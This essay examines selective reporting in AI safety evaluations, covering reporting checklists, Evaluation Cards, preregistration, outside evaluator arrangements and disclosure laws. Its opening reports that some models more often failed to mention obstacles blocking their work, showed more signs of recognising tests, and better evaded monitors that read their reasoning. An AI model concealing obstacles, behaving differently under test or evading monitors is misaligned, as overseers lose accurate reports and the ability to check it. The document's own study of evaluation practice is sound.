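Developers sometimes publish results that make a new model look worse. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But OpenAI also said in the announcement, where customers would see it, that in two tests the models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

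The system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was in a test, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The first finding weakens OpenAI's favourable results, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

This is good evidence against the idea that companies publish only flattering safety results. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI published everything, since a company could disclose moderate problems and withhold a severe one. In the example of 100 models, developers published two failures and withheld eight.

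Outside testers can fill some of the gaps. Gray Swan says it publishes every result from its own safety tests, and its tracker has reports on 78 models. The tracker also lists how many models were given each test: 54 for resistance to chemical weapons requests, and 20 for cheating on ordinary tasks. Readers can therefore see that many models have no cheating result, whereas most developers' reports don't show which results are missing.

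### Reasons for withholding results

A report that described how a model helped with a pathogen, or printed a successful jailbreak, could help an attacker. The Seoul commitments, which Google signed, let companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, though companies should still share the details with their home governments. The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold prompts and outputs, but a weaker one to withhold a test's name, date or overall score. However, publishing a low refusal rate could point attackers towards a vulnerable model before the developer has fixed it.

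Confidentiality may explain some omissions. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to avoid contamination, and a developer may want to hide its training methods from competitors. Neither concern seems to explain why Google would not say in April 2025 whether the British institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, since it confirmed in August that the institute had. Even then, Google did not name the other outside testers. The MIT AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI systems, also found that Google did not identify the outside red teamers it mentioned for the Gemini app.

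Testing every minor variant of a model thoroughly would be expensive, and a human uplift trial needs volunteers, supervision and time. A developer could reasonably rely on the results for a similar model if it showed that the two are similar enough. Bankston warns that versions adapted for a particular use, such as coding, can behave quite differently from the original. Safety reports also take a long time to read, since the system cards that Campsie and colleagues collected average about 30,700 words.

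Cost is a weak reason for a developer to leave out facts it already has. Stein-Perlman accepts that better testing is expensive but thinks companies could easily explain how they interpret their scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that publication lets outsiders scrutinise the methods and helps developers learn from each other, so competitors and the public get some of the benefit while the developer bears the cost. A company therefore has less incentive to publish than would be best for everyone, even when it has nothing to hide.

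A developer can keep a dangerous result confidential and still disclose that it ran the test, when, and why it is withholding the result. In the example of 100 models, readers would then know which 12 of the 62 missing results to ask about.

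## Reporting standards and whether they change what is reported

Few developers will disclose that they withheld a test unless they are expected to. Researchers, conferences and governments have therefore written rules about what a report must contain, how to run tests, and who else may see the results. Each kind of rule works better against some forms of selective reporting than others.

| Practice | Remedy most likely to catch it | How it works |
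|---|---|---|
| Averaging only over correct answers | Release of per-item results | Readers can recalculate the average over all answers |
| Weak baseline | Common rules for competing entrants | Rivals tune their own systems |
| Convenient subset | Checklist or template | Authors must give the full number of items and explain their choice |
| Best of many runs | Preregistration or a fixed number of runs | Authors commit before they see any scores |
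| Unpublished test | Outside evaluator with internal access | The evaluator can see tests that the report leaves out |

### Checklists and templates

In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began to require a completed checklist with each paper. Other groups have since written their own. These are the items that bear most directly on selection:

- The NeurIPS checklist asks whether the abstract matches the results and whether the paper has error bars. The current version also asks whether the project used more computing power than the reported experiments needed, for example on failed runs.
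- The Responsible NLP checklist, which conferences on language processing use, asks whether a figure comes from a single run, a mean or a maximum.
- *REFORMS*, for scientists who use machine learning in other fields, covers missing data, the choice of model and settings, baselines and margins of error.
- McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, ask developers who test for dangerous chemical and biological knowledge how they chose any subset of questions, how many runs they did and what happened under other conditions.
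- Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe a system that compiles published results automatically. It flags missing settings and scores on which two sources disagree.

A yes-or-no answer can be too coarse. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), a study of NeurIPS's own reviewing, answers "yes" to the question about error bars, but its explanation is more useful because it says that one figure has none.

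An appendix to the REFORMS checklist collects evidence of the reporting gaps that the checklist addresses. In one review of 49 long-term health studies, all gave the number of participants at the start, but only 25 gave the number remaining at each later stage. Readers of the other 24 could not tell which denominator applied. In another review, of 50 language processing papers from 2018, about three-quarters gave some information about the best hyperparameters, but at most a tenth gave details of the search for them. Readers who don't know how many settings were tried can't estimate how much of the best score is due to luck.

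Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, propose a 21-question sheet on which researchers must justify their test data, among other things. They describe a study on predicting autism that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so the score was probably too high. A researcher who had to justify the test set in writing would have had to disclose the exclusion or knowingly omit it.

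### STREAM applied to a mock result

STREAM has the most detailed items on selective reporting. A grader gives each of its 28 criteria a full point, half a point or nothing. STREAM covers tests for dangerous abilities, and a low score on these tests makes a model look safer.

Suppose a developer publishes these two sentences about a model: "On our virology troubleshooting test, Model Q scored 40%, below the 52% average of human experts. We conclude that it lacks expert-level ability."

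The developer used 120 of the test's 200 questions. In three runs, Q scored 40% without tools, 48% with a search tool, and 55% with the search tool and more time. In the first run, Q refused 18 questions, which the developer counted as wrong. The experts answered all 200 questions.

| STREAM asks for | Credit | What the answer would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions, and how the developer chose a subset | 0 | 120 of 200 |
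| Number of runs and a margin of error | 0 | One run in each of three setups |
| Results under other conditions | 0 | 48% and 55% |
| Active safeguards and refusals | 0 | 18 refusals |
| A suitable summary figure, with a reason for choosing it | 0.5 | 40% is the lowest of three |
| Human scores, and differences in the test people took | 0.5 | Experts answered a longer test |
| What result would have changed the conclusion | 0 | The developer set no threshold |

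The mock report would get about one point out of seven, and the facts it leaves out matter. Q answered 48 of the 120 questions correctly in the first run. Its score on all 200 questions could be from 24% to 64%, a range that includes the experts' 52%. It was right on 47% of the 102 questions it did not refuse. With tools and more time, it scored above the experts. The standard error of that score is about 4.5 points, so it doesn't show that Q is better than the experts, but the developer can no longer conclude that Q is worse.

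The developer could answer these items fully in a few sentences, but some problems would still go undetected. If the developer had also run a second test, on which Q clearly beat the experts, and left it out, the report's grade would be no lower, because STREAM grades only the evaluations that appear in a report. A grader who has only the report also can't check a developer's claim that it tried no other conditions. And because McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to judge the reporting, a thorough account of a poor test can get full marks.

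*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies STREAM to three reports from spring 2025 and illustrates why the reporting items matter. OpenAI had given o3 a virology test in which each question has one correct option, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find every correct option. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. The recommendation came too late for OpenAI to follow, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might affect the results.

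The same paper adds the human scores that Google left out of its Gemini 2.5 Pro report. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and came close on the other three. However, the experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests.

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports met the criterion fully or in part. No report met the other seven, which include an example question and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Developers published these reports before STREAM existed, so the low scores are a baseline for judging later reports rather than evidence that developers ignored the standard.

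### What Evaluation Cards found

Software produces Evaluation Cards, so nobody has to fill in a form. It collects scores from leaderboards, test harnesses and other public sources, matches different names for the same model or benchmark, and shows which details are missing. Reuel and colleagues applied it to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models.

One study defines a minimum set of settings that someone would need to rerun a test, such as the limit on output length. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside group had reported results. The outside groups gave 16.6% of the minimum settings on average, and the developers gave none.

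These figures may exaggerate the problem, since a developer could have put a setting in an appendix that the software did not read. They also measure only whether a reader could repeat a test, which is one part of selective reporting. The field for a preregistration link was empty in every case, but the field belongs to the new system, so this is weak evidence of how often evaluators preregister.

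The comparison between sources bears more directly on selection. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Several organisations had used the same metric in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of these (52%) the results differed by more than the system's 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be noise, because the threshold ignores sampling error, but a reader who sees only one source cannot notice any of them.

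The system does not issue grades or penalties. It would flag the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores if both were in the database, but it could not detect an unpublished score.

### Compliance and box-ticking

Mandatory items change what authors write. *What Limits Us?* (2026) counts the papers with a separate limitations section at ACL and EMNLP, two language processing conferences. After the section became mandatory, 97.8% of EMNLP papers had one in 2022, and all had one by 2025. Of the 30 papers without one in 2022, 20 discussed their limitations elsewhere.

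Recommendations can also affect what is reported. REFORMS cites a review of education research in which the reviewers could detect missing data in 16% of studies from 1999 and 42% of studies from 2003. Between those years, an American Psychological Association task force recommended that authors report missing data. The reviewers attribute the increase to more open reporting.

The evidence on more technical items is weaker. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) compares authors' checklist answers with an earlier review of 50 papers and finds signs that reporting improved and then levelled off. Some of the improvement could be because authors were describing their own work, whereas the earlier figures came from researchers who read the papers. About 77% of reviewers who gave feedback found the checklist at least somewhat useful.

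Authors can also decide that a checklist item does not apply to them. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that authors said they had clearly defined their metrics and statistics in 87% of papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2019, but judged error bars not applicable in 36%. Some of those papers may have been purely theoretical, though probably not all.

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined 73,922 answers from papers at EMNLP 2025. The checklist has main questions, such as whether the authors used any datasets or software, and follow-up questions about the details. An author who answers "no" to a follow-up question has to explain why. In the main track, 45% of these explanations were empty or had at most ten words. In 15.5% of main-track checklists, an author answered "no" to a main question and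 then "yes" to a follow-up that depended on it. (The abstract gives a figure of 6% for all checklists.)

This is good evidence that many authors fill in the form carelessly, but weaker evidence that they hide results, because a short explanation can be adequate and a contradictory answer may still point to the right information. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier finding that papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Better papers may report more, but authors who know about the pattern also have a reason to tick "yes".

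All of these studies measured what authors disclosed or ticked on a checklist, not whether reported improvements became smaller or more accurate. A conference could therefore reach full compliance without reducing selective reporting.

### Commitments made before the results

Preregistration works differently because researchers commit to a plan before knowing which choice will look best. They submit it to a public registry, which records the date. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper and find registered studies that the researchers never published.

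*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly assign people to have access to an AI system or not. Such experiments include the human uplift trials that developers use to assess dangerous abilities. The paper names selective outcome reporting as a threat, such as when a study measures eight outcomes and reports only the two with significant effects. Guideline 4 calls for researchers to preregister their plan and describe any departure from it. Guideline 26 requires them to choose one primary outcome before the experiment begins.

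If the AI system has no effect and the eight outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. With a single outcome chosen in advance, the chance is 5%. The guidelines also recommend a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new claims, which would lower the chance across all eight outcomes to 4%.

A developer that wants to show its model is safe would prefer to find no effect. Suppose a trial measures eight outcomes, the model really does help people with a dangerous task, and each outcome independently has an 80% chance of showing this. The chance that at least one outcome misses the effect is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so a developer free to choose an outcome after seeing the results could usually find one on which the model seemed harmless. Fixing the primary outcome in advance reduces that chance to 20%, and a larger trial would reduce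 it further.

A preregistered plan protects readers only if someone compares it with the paper. The guidelines therefore distinguish between researchers who say they followed a practice, those who share the material, and those whose material an independent party has checked. They also warn that preregistration does little to prevent selective reporting unless researchers disclose all the outcomes.

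Nobody has yet tested whether following these guidelines improves AI research, as the paper acknowledges. The best-known evidence on whether reporting standards change results comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when the main American registry opened, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of 25 later trials, only two (8%) did. Registration may explain only part of the drop, because other things changed over the same period, including the quality of ordinary care. But it very likely contributed, by taking away researchers' freedom to choose their outcome.

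Preregistration suits a trial or a final comparison better than exploratory work, in which evaluators need to revise their prompts as they go.

### Fixed rules and shared records

A benchmark's organisers can also choose the metric and how it is measured. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson et al., 2020) describes a benchmark that measures how long each system takes to train a model to a set quality. Entrants run each image task five times and most other tasks ten times, and the organisers discard the fastest and slowest times and average the rest. In the stricter of two divisions, entrants must also train the same model in essentially the same way, so the results mainly compare their hardware and software.

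Entrants who could report the fastest of five runs would gain about 1.16 standard deviations from luck. Averaging the middle three runs instead removes nearly all of that gain. Rivals also enter and tune their own systems, which makes an undertuned baseline less likely. But entrants choose their tasks, so a company can still skip any on which its chips do badly.

Rules on the number of attempts matter for AI agents as well. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MLE-bench, which tests agents on past data science competitions. With one setup, OpenAI's o1-preview reached medal level in 16.9% of single attempts, but at least one of eight attempts did so in 34.1% of cases. A comparison of agents is fair only if they all have the same number of attempts, as with attacks on safeguards, and the same amount of time.

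A shared harness prevents mismatched comparisons like the one between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can suit some models better than others. Evaluation Cards partly avoid this problem by converting results from several common harnesses into one format, Every Eval Ever, which records the settings.

That format can also hold results for each test item. Per-item results are the most general remedy for misleading averages, because readers can choose the denominator. In the earlier example of models A and B, readers could calculate every average in the first table from a file with 100 rows per model, each giving the number of tokens and whether the answer was correct. They could also use the file to see which answers flipped after compression and which tasks an evaluator left out, and to apply a metric that counts failures.

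Publishing the questions and answers could contaminate a private test. An evaluator can avoid this by giving each question a number and withholding its text. Readers could still recalculate the averages, but they could not check the judge's decisions.

Per-item files do not show how many runs a developer made before publishing one. A developer could run a benchmark 20 times and release a complete file for only the best run. Releasing these files therefore works best with a rule that fixes the number of runs or requires the developer to publish all of them.

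### Terms for outside evaluators

An evaluator inside a company may be able to find tests and runs that never appeared in a report, but how much the public learns about them depends on the evaluator's contract with the company.

METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could assess Anthropic's account but could not look for evidence missing from it.

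In October, Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Six of them work with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material.

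The first results, published on 5 November, show both the value and the limits of this arrangement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could have vetoed such a disagreement under the older terms.

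In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations. Readers do know that evidence is missing, and a table in the report describes what METR could and couldn't discuss.

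OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Both companies therefore control confidential details but not the overall conclusions. An agreed scope makes selective reporting harder to find, because an assessor may never see a test outside it. A delay could also mean an unfavourable result appears only after people have started using the model. Four assessors have an advantage over one because they have different expertise and can disagree. The arrangements are too new to show whether either company has changed what it publishes in its own reports.

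### What the laws require

Three laws or codes now cover safety reports from the developers of the most advanced models. They deal mainly with severe risks, so they usually don't cover a misleading speedup or hallucination rate.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report on each new model, describing how the company ran and scored its evaluations. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random sampling stops the company from choosing flattering examples, but five is a small number. If 10% of outputs were harmful, five samples would include at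 least one of them only 41% of the time.

The public may see only a summary of the report, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The duties behind the code have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them under the Act from August 2026.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of one. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as possible, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties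 of up to $1 million per violation.

The law defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, with an exception for testing and development. That definition would probably have covered the public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google could not have postponed its report by calling the model a preview. But the law requires only summaries and does not specify the number of runs, the denominator or the other conditions that STREAM covers, so a vague summary might comply.

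New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that bring it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of what developers disclosed before and after these rules took effect. Such a comparison would need to separate the effect of the rules from that of outside pressure, since several developers were already publishing long system cards beforehand.

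### Burden, honesty and misuse

Reporting takes time, and developers often work on tight commercial schedules. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the burden by asking mainly for information that a careful evaluator already has. They provide a three-page template and found that many criteria need only a few sentences. Reuel and colleagues are more sceptical of forms, which they say have not been widely adopted and duplicate work across teams, so they automated theirs. The burden is much greater when a standard requires new experiments, since a small laboratory might not be able to afford seven more runs of an expensive agent benchmark. A standard could ask small groups only to explain why they skipped the extra runs.

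A more basic objection is that authors fill in most of these forms themselves and can give false answers, through dishonesty or carelessness. In 2024 NeurIPS tried using a language model to check authors' answers. In one example in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), an author said that certain figures had error bars, and the model responded that this answer "suggests adherence" to the guidelines, which mostly repeats the author's claim. REFORMS cites a stronger warning from biomedical research, where authors promised in 1,792 papers to share their data on request but did not do so for 93% of them.

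Self-reporting still has some value. A false statement is easier to challenge than an omission, and in California a misleading statement about catastrophic risk can now lead to a penalty. An honest author may also add a detail they would otherwise have forgotten. But requiring authors to deposit data and logs before publication is more reliable than accepting a promise to provide them, because an editor can check that the files exist and outsiders can rerun the analysis.

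Full disclosure in a safety report could help someone build a weapon or bypass a safeguard. STREAM lets a developer omit a dangerous detail and still receive credit if it shares the detail with an independent party, such as a government safety institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. It also accepts an example question with the hazardous parts blacked out.

This answers the concern about misuse fairly well, because the details readers need to detect selective reporting, such as the number of questions and runs, are rarely dangerous to publish.
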